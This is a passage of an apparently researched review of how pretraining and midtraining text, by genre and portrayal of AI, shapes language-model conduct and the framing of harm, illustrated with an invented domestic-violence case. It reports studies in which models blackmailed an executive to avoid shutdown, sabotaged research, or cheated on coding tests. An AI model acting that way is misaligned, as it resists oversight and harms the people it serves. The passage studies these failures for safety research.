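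Post-training narrowed the differences, but the model trained on positive documents still chose the misaligned action in only 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on negative documents also did better than the ordinary one, at 21 percent. The team suggests that a model with a clear idea of bad conduct may be easier to train away from it. But when the negative documents came late, the models still chose the misaligned action in 42 or 43 percent of cases after post-training, more often than the ordinary model.

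Each condition had only one training run because a run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. A second run with a different random seed might have changed the smaller effects, but probably not the drop from 45 to 9 percent.

### How close the documents were to the test

The synthetic documents describe an AI that faces a dilemma, considers a tempting action and makes a choice. The test questions have the same structure, and even the held-out ones were written by the same model about similar risks. The experiment is good evidence that documents can change a model's predictions about AIs in such dilemmas, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. On a broad personality questionnaire, the base models differed little in traits such as openness and agreeableness. The positive documents did lower scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference.

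In an appendix, Tice and colleagues also tested fiction on its own, which is more relevant to genre than their main result. They took models with filtered pretraining data and added one of three kinds of positive text during midtraining: the scenario documents; 5,219 pieces of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion; or 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a token new to the model.

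Both kinds of fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than the scenario documents did, though the stories about the new being helped somewhat when the prompt identified the model as that being. These results don't show that fiction is a weak way to train models, because the stories were mostly about other characters and events and rarely involved the high-stakes choices in the test. The scenario documents also contained science fiction. A test of genre alone would need the same dilemma, with the same outcome, written as a story and as a news report.

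The comparison between filtering and adding text is suggestive but has a similar problem. The positive documents often show an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it, while the filtered model was trained on few such scenes. If depictions of harm work the same way, a corpus with stories that show Mark's violence and judge it might be better than one without any violence. This is only a possibility, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the judgement in the documents from the effect of the example of good conduct.

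### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of the model: one trained on 230,000 positive documents (about 340 million tokens), one trained on the same number of negative documents, and one that skipped this step. All three then went through post-training for reasoning, with examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

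On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on positive documents behaved best of the three and the one trained on negative documents behaved worst, as expected. The differences between models were smaller than in the original study, and all three models behaved far better overall. The differences were smaller still on the questions from the textbook.

The pattern did not hold on seven conversational tests, which included deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and a blackmail scenario. The model trained on positive documents and the one trained on negative documents scored about the same on five. The positive model did better on blackmail, and the negative model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tests in which the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by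 cheating, the average scores of all three models were statistically indistinguishable.

On every conversational test, the model behaved at least as well with either set of documents as with none, and substantially better on blackmail. Stories of AIs doing wrong apparently made this model behave better, which fits poorly with the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. OpenAI suggests that documents on either side make misalignment more prominent to the model, which may then learn good conduct more easily during reinforcement learning. In that case the topic of the documents would matter more than the side they took. The researchers did not check whether the documents had instead taught the models to recognize tests, which would also improve the scores.

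### Stories about an admirable AI

Anthropic's evidence comes from a particular failure of its Claude models. In a simulated company, an AI with access to the staff's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and that the same executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 percent of trials. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

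- Training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded such conduct.
- The conduct had spread from other parts of post-training, such as training for technical skill.
- Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

The researchers now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the simulation it could read and send email. The model's behavior also improved during further reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which counts against the idea that such training was causing the problem.

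In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. The researchers infer that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go, and that the name Claude partly restored its trained character. The result suggests that safety training had linked good conduct to the name, but it doesn't show where the model learned what an AI with another name would do.

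Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations directly. A model wrote 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The stories were plainly fictional and not specifically about blackmail. A base model trained on them, and then on ordinary chat examples, showed significantly less misconduct in the simulations than a model given only the chat examples.

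A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the documents were written as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Another experiment added about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Many were about ordinary conversations with users. With these stories, blackmail and similar misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

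The stories describe the AI's reasons as well as its actions, and a separate experiment with chat examples suggests that reasons matter. Examples in which the assistant only avoided misconduct reduced the misconduct rate from 22 to 15 percent, while examples in which it also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent. This resembles Brazilek and Dunn's result for moral vocabulary, although this experiment compared two sets of chat examples rather than two kinds of story.

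Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories were responsible for the improvement, and any stories in which an AI is kind might have worked. They compared the first set of stories with no stories, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement would have come from stories about something else.

### Was science fiction the source?

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations about AI from science fiction. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic gave a broader explanation, attributing the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) went further, reporting that the company had traced the behaviour to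 science fiction.

The experiments show that adding stories changes how a model behaves, but not that other stories caused the behavior in the first place. If training on support-service leaflets stopped a model from excusing Mark, we still wouldn't know whether it had learned the excuse from romance novels, court judgments or its post-training. The news site Silicon Canals (2026) published a correction in October for this reason, after calling science fiction the proven cause.

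The blackmail could plausibly have other sources. Thrillers and crime reports about people also describe secret affairs and threats to expose them, and a filter for text about AI would not remove these. The model might also have inferred that blackmail would serve the goal in its instructions. In one published transcript, it reasons from its "primary goal of serving American interests" that it must prevent its replacement. Stories about evil AI could make such reasoning more likely, but a model could reason this way without them.

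Science fiction had high influence scores for Grosse and colleagues' shutdown query, which fits Anthropic's account. The improvement Tice and colleagues got from filtering also fits, but their filter removed research papers and news about AI along with the fiction. A direct test would be to remove only the science fiction, pretrain again and run the blackmail scenario. Nobody seems to have done this with a model capable enough to act in the simulation.

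*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Those models' training changed in many ways besides the stories, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stories alone. Silicon Canals notes that Anthropic qualifies the claim of perfect scores in a footnote, because Sonnet 4.5 still had a nonzero blackmail rate, below 1 percent, and later models may have seen descriptions of the test during pretraining.

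### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every respect, as the table shows.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini | Claude models of small and middle size |
| Added text | Documents about the test's dilemmas | A subset of the same documents | Stories and documents about Claude's constitution |
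| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion late in training | About 0.34 billion tokens | 0.014 billion to over 0.3 billion tokens |
| Later training | Conversations and preferred answers, some about safety | Reasoning, with no safety training | Chat examples, and in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Main tests | Questions with two answers | The same questions, conversations and agent tasks | Simulated blackmail and sabotage |

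The studies mostly agree on the tests they share. OpenAI reproduced the order of Tice and colleagues' results on the same questions, and its model trained on positive documents did better on the blackmail test, as Anthropic's did. They disagree about how far the effect extends beyond such tests and whether negative documents do harm.

The amount of text is unlikely to explain much. Anthropic's researchers got a clear effect from 14 million tokens, about a twenty-fourth of what OpenAI used, though blackmail kept falling as they added more. The kind of text is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's documents each showed an AI making one choice in one dilemma, while Anthropic's described a whole character and the principles behind it, which a model could more easily apply to a new situation.

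Later training probably matters as much. In Anthropic's experiments on persistence, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, so it reinforced what the documents had taught. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical questions, which a model could give without using anything it had learned about good AIs.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this point. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world, where the original pretraining corpus should have little bearing. The team trained one model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest.

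When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen against the charter, and the figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, this model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model might similarly explain in the abstract that abuse is never the victim's fault, then write the apology that a controlling boyfriend has demanded.

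The effect also depended on the type of training. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when fine-tuning used example answers, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. This fits OpenAI's result, although Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and studied a much simpler kind of choice.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reported a mixed result for Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers trained the model on model-written forum threads, blog posts, emails and papers about a Gemini with good traits. Its behavior improved on most but not all of four tests that were unlike the training data. The team had spent many weeks without a positive result, and its early models could name the traits without reliably showing them.

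Many of the early documents told the same story, in which a character criticizes Gemini and then realizes that Gemini was right all along. The team suspected that this plot was sending the model a muddled signal and changed its instructions to avoid it. It made several other changes at the same time, so the effect of the plot alone is unknown. Still, the suspicion is a useful warning for anyone who writes synthetic stories about violence, because a large set of stories in which Anna excuses Mark before she understands what he did would also contain many excuses.

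There is also some debate about whether a model might later reject such training. A LessWrong commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic. The commenter expects this to make little difference, citing earlier work in which the reliability of a document's source hardly affected what models learned from it. Anthropic's experiment, which used plainly fictional stories, is consistent with that. A text can apparently change a model's conduct even if the model does not treat it as fact.

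### From an AI's conduct to accounts of harm

None of these experiments measured how a model describes harm to people. A model could refuse to blackmail anyone and still summarize the broken wrist with "Mark lost control". The studies also mix genres too thoroughly to show much about the separate effects of fiction, news or papers. Tice and colleagues have released their documents, so a researcher could train one model on only the science fiction passages and another on only the news articles about the same dilemmas. Doing this late in training would take a small fraction of the original compute.

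Text may also affect behaviour differently here. Self-fulfilling misalignment depends on the model identifying with a character, because the prompt identifies it as an AI and the corpus contains examples of how AIs act. A model that summarizes what happened to Anna has the role of narrator or adviser, not of Mark. The obvious counterpart to Anthropic's stories would therefore be text in which someone describes violence well or gives good advice about it, such as the support-service leaflet, rather than stories with an admirable boyfriend.

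A September 2026 study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, comes a little closer to the framing of harm. O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that show an AI giving bad advice in a special mode, marked by a new token. In one document, a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm asks what to do, and the AI blames sore muscles. A note then explains that the answer deliberately plays down signs of a heart attack, and that the AI would normally send the user to emergency care.

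The team next fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with prompts that placed it in the special mode. Outside that mode, the model gave risky advice in 21 percent of answers, compared with 49 percent for a model given the same prompts but not the documents. The comments may have helped to confine the bad advice to its context, though the team did not test the same documents without the comments. The method did not work reliably for models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the special mode brought back some of the bad advice. O'Brien and colleagues reduced risky advice more with a simpler method that needed no documents. They told the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives dangerous advice, then left out that instruction when they tested it.

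## Training on one genre, or leaving one out

The experiments on portrayals of AI mixed several genres. Other researchers have varied one kind of text at a time, by removing it from a corpus, training a model on it alone, or training an existing model further on it. They measured general ability, abusive language and political opinions, but nobody seems to have measured how the resulting models frame harm.

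### Removing one source at a time

An early large experiment of this kind used the Pile, a public corpus made from 22 collections. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) sorted the collections into nine kinds of source and pretrained nine models of 1.5 billion parameters, leaving a different kind out of each. They tested how well each model answered questions, how well it recognized toxic text after fine-tuning, and how often it wrote toxic text. The table shows some of the changes relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

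| Source removed | Share of corpus | Answering questions | Recognizing toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Selected web pages | 6.9% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Social media | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Removing books reduced toxic writing more than removing anything else, even though books made up only about 7% of the corpus. If removing books affected framing in a similar way, a model trained without novels might excuse Mark less often but also be worse at recognizing an excuse.

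The figure of −6.2 is less reliable than it looks. It seems to be the average of the relative changes on three tests. The share of toxic continuations fell from 88.9 to 87.4 percent after toxic prompts, and from 45.4 to 43.5 percent after harmless ones. The third test, which uses prompts about gender, race and religion, accounts for about two thirds of the average. Its score fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with a margin of 0.7 or 0.8 on each number. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so a second run might have put the selected web pages ahead of books.

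### Training on one kind of text

Myntti and colleagues instead trained each model on a single register, using 1.71 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens per model. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the model trained on descriptions of people and things answered 45.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 44.7 percent for opinion pieces, 44.1 percent for narratives and 41.8 percent for news. A model trained on an ordinary mixture of web text scored 45.7 percent, and the best combination, of instructions, descriptions and opinion, scored 47.5 percent.

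The benchmark closest to the framing of harm is SocialIQA, the test of everyday social situations that Matlin and colleagues also used. Scores on it rose by at most about three percentage points during training. The narrative model did well, but a model trained on pages that mix instructions with information improved as much, so the result is weak evidence that stories teach a model about people.

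The genres ranked differently in a Norwegian project. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on the collection of Norway's National Library, which has digitized almost every book in Norwegian. Newspapers raised the model's average score on 28 Norwegian tasks by 6.37 percent and nonfiction books raised it by 3.22 percent, while fiction lowered it by 1.40 percent.

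News helped in the Norwegian study but was among the weakest registers in the study by Myntti and colleagues. The studies differ in language, in tests and in whether the model had already trained on other text. Edited newspapers also differ from web text that a classifier labels as news, so a finding about "news" from one corpus may not hold for another.

The poor result for fiction may also have an explanation other than the genre itself. The fiction collection is less than half the size of the nonfiction one, so if both models trained for the same number of tokens, the fiction model went through its books more than twice as often. The tests also covered little that fiction was likely to improve. The fiction model did best on the one measure of varied writing. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot understanding, and suggest studying types of fiction, such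 as fantasy and historical fiction, separately.

Training on fiction can change how a model handles other genres. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. One version was trained only on Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia plus a collection of novels, with 2 billion words each. When tested on Wikipedia articles held out from training, the version trained with novels was better at predicting words to do with people, including their identity and how they persist through a text. If novels affect how a model completes an encyclopedia article about a person, they could plausibly affect how it summarizes a police report, though better prediction of such words is weak evidence that a model would describe violence differently.

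### Varying genre and opinion together

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, came closer to the design needed to study framing, because they varied the kind of text and its point of view separately. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit, making six corpora of about the same size, and removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful. They continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus and then had them respond to 62 political statements. The answers place a model on two scales from −10 to 10, one for social and one for economic views.

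The models mostly shifted toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) on the social scale. Most shifts were much smaller, and training on more text for longer did not push the model to either extreme.

Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social views more than news did, by 1.60 points on average compared with 0.64. News had the larger effect on economic views, moving them by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit.

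The team then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The two left-leaning versions were better at detecting hatred of Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, by half a point to two points. The right-leaning versions were better at detecting hatred of white people. The paper also describes them as better at detecting hatred of men, but those results were mixed. The version trained on right-leaning news scored 86.9, while the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 83.7, the lowest of the four, so for hatred of men the kind of text mattered more than its politics.

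This is good evidence that ordinary, non-hateful text can change which harms a model recognizes. It doesn't show how the model would describe those harms, and both models are far smaller and older than current assistants.

Later work on political content is mostly observational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the political stance of OLMo 3's training documents with the model's own answers. The stance of the midtraining data correlated with that of the base model at 0.91, and the correlation was 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. So even before post-training, the model's opinions closely resemble those in its data. But a correlation with the corpus as a whole can't show whether news, forums or blogs were responsible.

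### What changes along with the genre

When researchers remove a genre and fill the space with the rest of the corpus, every other genre gets a larger share. If the removed genre had share *s* and another had share *p*, the other's new share is

$$p'=\frac{p}{1-s}$$

Removing the general web crawl from the Pile raises the share of books from 6.9 to 9.4 percent. A change in the model could then come from the missing web pages or the larger share of books.

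Adding a genre has the same problem in reverse. When Myntti and colleagues added discussion forums to a mixture of five kinds of text, the average score fell from 47.2 to 46.4 percent. They could not tell whether the forums themselves lowered the score or whether it fell because each of the other kinds shrank from a fifth of the mixture to a sixth.

Genres also differ in more than their conventions. The books in the Pile are its longest and most readable documents. They have the most profanity and sexual content, and an automatic filter rates their quality as high. Leaving them out therefore removes long documents, careful editing and sex scenes at once. Topic varies with genre too, and Feng and colleagues suggest that training on Reddit shifted models' social views so much because political arguments there tend to be about social issues.

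A comparison of genres can easily overlook when the texts were written. Feng and colleagues divided their corpora at January 2017, when Donald Trump became president. Training on the later text usually moved a model further from the political centre than training on earlier text from the same sources. Attitudes to violence in marriage have changed over a much longer period, so old novels and recent leaflets would differ in their treatment of Mark for reasons that have little to do with genre.

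Conversely, removing a genre may change nothing because other genres contain the same material. Removing academic papers from the Pile slightly improved answers to academic questions, by 2.2, while removing the general web crawl lowered them by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues think this is because the web crawl and books also cover many academic subjects. Excuses for jealous men are surely at least as widespread as academic knowledge, so a researcher who removed romance novels and saw no change could not conclude that the model had learned nothing from them.

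General benchmarks would not reveal these effects. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the share of pretraining data that came from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, from zero to a quarter. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, was 31.2 percent with no 4chan posts and 32.8 percent when they made up a fifth of the data.

*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) controls for form while changing content. It continued the pretraining of one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on long, careful accounts of decisions that affect people, nature and AI systems, and of a second copy on the same amount of similar writing without the material on welfare. On 40 ecological dilemmas, the original model found the option that protected all three parties 55 percent of the time. The first copy found it 82.5 percent of the time and the second 42.5 percent, so thoughtful prose alone did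 not produce the improvement. The fall from 55 to 42.5 percent is a difference of only five answers, and it comes from one training run. A study of genre needs the reverse control, with the same content in different forms.

### The same events in four genres

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would answer the question. A model would write each of a set of invented events as a romance scene, a police report, a podcast transcript and a support-service leaflet. Researchers would then train otherwise identical models on one genre each and measure how they frame new events.

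The nearest attempt, *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), studied how models memorize facts. GPT-4o expanded 100 short premises for fictional events into outlines of people, places and details, then turned the outlines into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The researchers mixed these into ordinary web text at 5 percent and continued training several base models on the mixture. In some runs they left out every news article or every blog post. The models learned about as much as when every style was included, so facts carried over easily from one style to another. Nobody has shown whether excuses for harm carry over in the same way.

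With some changes, their method would suit a study of framing. The outline for Anna's case should state both that Mark feared losing her and that he meant to stop her leaving, so that a writer in any genre could choose what to stress without inventing a motive. Every version should state what the injury was and who caused it, and a second model could discard versions that don't. But real police reports often minimize harm by leaving out who caused it. The experiment would miss the effect of that omission and so underestimate what models learn from real police reports.

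For a study of genre, the instructions should let writers exaggerate and judge, as long as the facts of the event stay the same. *MANTIS* (2026), a project on detecting fake news, includes stricter prompts for rewriting an article in the style of a tabloid. They ask for a forceful opening and short sentences but forbid exaggeration, insinuation and any new fact or judgement. These rules would isolate style, but the resulting articles would not be sensational, so few readers would recognize them as tabloid writing.

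With that freedom, the romance scenes would mostly excuse Mark and the leaflets would all condemn him. If the romance model made more excuses, the cause could be the genre or just the excuses in its training text. One remedy, based on Feng and colleagues' design, is to write every genre in two versions, one that excuses the violence and one that condemns it. This is a larger version of the test proposed earlier for single features such as certainty.

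The four sets of documents should also match in length, variety and number of tokens. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that synthetic documents were better at teaching models false facts when they agreed with one another and stated the fact directly, while attributing them to credible institutions made little difference. Leaflets repeat the same message more than romances do, so they might have a stronger effect for that reason alone if variety isn't matched. The result about institutions also makes it less likely that a police report would influence a model through its official authority.

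Each synthetic document should replace the same ordinary document in every run, so that the rest of the corpus stays identical. Two doses, such as 0.1 and 1 percent of the tokens, would show whether more synthetic text has a larger effect. With four genres, two doses and three random seeds, the experiment needs 24 training runs. Three more runs without synthetic documents would show whether a genre made the framing better or worse.

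### Testing advice and fiction separately

The models should then respond to events that appear in none of the training documents. This needs checking, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models also improved on questions about events they had not trained on, probably because GPT-4o had written similar details into different stories. Researchers studying framing should therefore include some test cases written by people.

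Researchers would prompt a model for advice or a plain summary in one group of tests and for fiction in another. If training on romance made the model excuse Mark only in stories, it would have learned the conventions of romance. If it also excused him when a woman asked whether to go back to him, its default framing would have changed, which would be more worrying. Researchers could use preference scores for both groups and code a sample of freely written answers.

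*Narrative Flattening* (2026) offers a method for fiction that works on both base models and assistants. The researchers took four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, from the base model to the finished assistant, and gave each one the first 40 to 90 percent of stories written by people. They then compared each model's continuation with the original ending. Post-training narrowed the range of themes, emotions and styles. A difference between the romance model and the police-report model could therefore shrink after post-training simply because assistants write more alike.

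This is one reason to test every model before and after post-training. Another is that *Helpfulness Hurts* found that a compassionate stance can persist through one kind of post-training and largely disappear under another. All the models should receive the same post-training, and adding a second recipe would be useful if money allowed.

Three seeds are too few to detect small differences between genres reliably. If researchers estimate the standard deviation between seeds from all eight combinations of genre and dose, two genres must differ by about 1.7 times that amount to pass the usual 5 percent test. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in the preference score, the experiment could detect a difference of roughly 0.09 but would often miss smaller ones. Four genres also make six pairs to compare at each dose, which calls for a stricter threshold.

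### What it would cost

Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each run, which trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, 24 runs would take 480,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million, assuming a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

To save compute, every run could start from the same pretrained model and vary only midtraining, which used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. If training time rises in proportion to tokens, each run would take about 1,800 hours.

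| Version | Runs | H100-hours per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of pretraining and midtraining | 24 | 20,000 | 480,000 |
| Midtraining only | 24 | about 1,800 | roughly 45,000 |
| Midtraining only, with excusing and condemning versions | 48 | about 1,800 | roughly 90,000 |

The estimate for midtraining may be low. De la Rosa and colleagues used 13,800 H100-hours to train a model of similar size on about 256 billion tokens. At that rate, a run on 50 billion tokens would take about 2,700 hours, and 24 runs would take about 65,000. Midtraining also uses longer documents, which take more computation per token. The total would also include post-training, the three runs without synthetic documents, and writing the documents. Even so, the version with both stances would probably take much less computation than the full experiment with 24 runs, and it would separate the effect of genre from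 that of endorsement, which the full experiment would not.

The cheaper version has serious limits. Its starting model has already trained on the whole web, including many romances and crime reports, so the results would show only whether late training on a genre can change how the model already frames harm. Late text can also have an outsized effect. Tice and colleagues' negative documents changed the base model far more when they came at the end of training than when ten times as many were spread throughout. A large effect in midtraining would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of the same genre across pretraining. The three seeds would also vary only the last stage, so they could not show how much two separately pretrained models differ in their framing by chance.

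Both versions add new documents to ordinary web text, which still contains real romances. They would therefore test what a model can learn from a genre, but not what happens when the genre is missing. To learn what the existing romances contribute, researchers would have to find them, replace them with a fixed set of other documents and pretrain again. Three such runs would take another 60,000 hours. Midtraining can't replace these runs, because by then the model has already learned from the romances.

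## What changing the corpus could do

A developer who wants a model to stop excusing Mark can remove documents from the corpus, change the share of each genre, rewrite documents, label them or add new ones. Researchers who test these measures mostly count how often a model writes abusive text or complies with harmful requests. A model could do both less often and still write that Mark "lost control", so these results are much better evidence of how each measure works than of how much it would change framing.

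### Removing documents

A developer can remove a kind of text by scoring every document with a classifier, dropping those above a threshold and replacing them with other text. Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but filters for harmful text in general have had less encouraging results.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. Every model then received post-training that included refusals, followed by a little training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. After this training, the model pretrained on unselected text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on documents scored 0 complied with 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues think that a model without examples of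 harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The harmless documents were also fewer and less varied, which may have contributed.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern before post-training. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four compared.

A filter can also fail because a model infers the removed information. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small models trained on invented facts about drugs. Some sentences go from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), which a patient might need to know. Others go from an effect to a drug ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"), which counts as harmful in the experiment because it helps someone hurt another person.

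Although the filter removed every harmful sentence, the model still gave harmful answers to 30.6 percent of requests when an attacker supplied the start of the reply, and to 43.2 percent after harmless further training. It could learn from harmless examples how to reverse facts about dangerous effects. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

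Excuses for violence could survive a filter in the same way. If a developer deletes every novel in which a man's violence proves his love, the remaining romances may still present jealousy as proof of love, and crime reports still describe jealous men hurting women. A model could combine the two and present violence as proof of love.

The filter would also delete novels that don't excuse abuse. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 romance novels excuse abuse, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of these and passes 90 percent of the others. It removes 4,500 novels that excuse abuse and 9,500 that don't. Many of the mistakes would probably be novels that condemn abuse, because they contain the same scenes. If the classifier judges only an extract, it could be given Anna's thought at the door without the two hundred pages in which she changes her mind. The filter would probably keep the police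 report, despite wording such as "altercation" and "sustained a fracture".

### Changing a genre's share

A developer can give a genre less weight without removing it, or up-sample another genre to raise its share. The effect may be smaller than the change in the corpus suggests. In the invented example from the first section, a prompt about Mark and Anna was fiction with probability 0.7, and the model presented jealousy as love 7.3 percent of the time. If halving the fiction in the corpus also halves its weight for this prompt, the probability of fiction becomes 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or about 0.54. The romantic continuation then falls to 5.8 percent, because fiction is only slightly less likely and the remaining novels present jealousy as they did before.

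Adding more of an undesirable genre to the pretraining data can even make its habits easier to remove from the model later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* trained one-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, then tried several ways of making them less abusive. The table shows average toxicity on one test, in which an automatic rater scores each text from 0 to 100.

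| Treatment | No 4chan posts | 10 percent 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Training on the 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than a model trained without the posts and treated the same way. The researchers propose that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so a concept that is rare in the corpus shares its direction with unrelated ones. More toxic examples would then give toxicity a more distinct direction, which later training or steering can change with less damage to other concepts. A tiny model trained on artificial sequences behaved as this explanation predicts.

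The advantage of training on 4chan posts has limits. Strong steering cut toxicity to 2.6 in the model trained with the posts, but it made that model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Training on preferred answers worked less well when the posts made up 20 percent of the data than when they made up 10 percent. The models with more 4chan posts also trained on more text overall, because the researchers added the posts to the clean data instead of replacing some of it.

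By analogy, a developer might keep some novels that excuse Mark so that the model represents excuses clearly enough for post-training to discourage them. But 4chan posts are easy to distinguish from clean web pages, while a sentence that excuses Mark can look like any other sentence in a court judgment. It is unclear whether extra examples would help the model separate excuses from explanations. Anyone who used the base model directly would also get more excuses.

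### Rewriting documents

Maini and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite documents with harm scores of 1 to 3. The rewrites keep the original information but explain why the content was harmful, and they take twelve forms, including podcasts and classroom lessons. The researchers turned the worst documents, those scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

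Adding the rewritten documents to the harmless ones reduced compliance with harmful requests from 43.8 to 33.6 percent. Adding the refusals as well reduced it to 25.1 percent, and then adding the moral articles reduced it to 20.0 percent. Because the moral articles were tested only in combination with the other additions, the experiment does not show their effect alone.

In the invented world of drugs, rewriting the harmful sentences led to more harmful answers than deleting them. Li and colleagues rewrote each sentence to describe the effect as dangerous, and the model still gave harmful answers to 43 percent of requests under one attack and 62 percent under the other. A likely reason is that the rewritten sentences still connected the drug with the effect.

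That weakness matters less for framing. A sentence that explains how to cause heart failure is dangerous because of the fact it contains, even with a warning around it. But in Mark's case, the developer wants to keep the fact that he broke Anna's wrist and remove only the excuse, and a good rewrite can do that.

A poor rewrite introduces a new frame. One of Maini and colleagues' printed examples starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption gives the place and year and describes two of the Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground. In the rewritten version, which was written to make a model safer, a parent tells a child that some people "did very hurtful things to others". The parent names racism and condemns what happened, but also calls it "a very complex issue" and mentions "a lack of understanding and respect". The printed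 part of the conversation omits the place, the year, the number of victims and the word "murder". This is minimizing by the definition used for Mark and Anna.

A rewriting model might likewise replace the grip in the scene at the door with "Mark behaved in a hurtful way", which would remove the broken wrist along with the romantic framing. A developer could reduce this risk by listing the facts of each scene before the model rewrites it and rejecting any rewrite that loses one.

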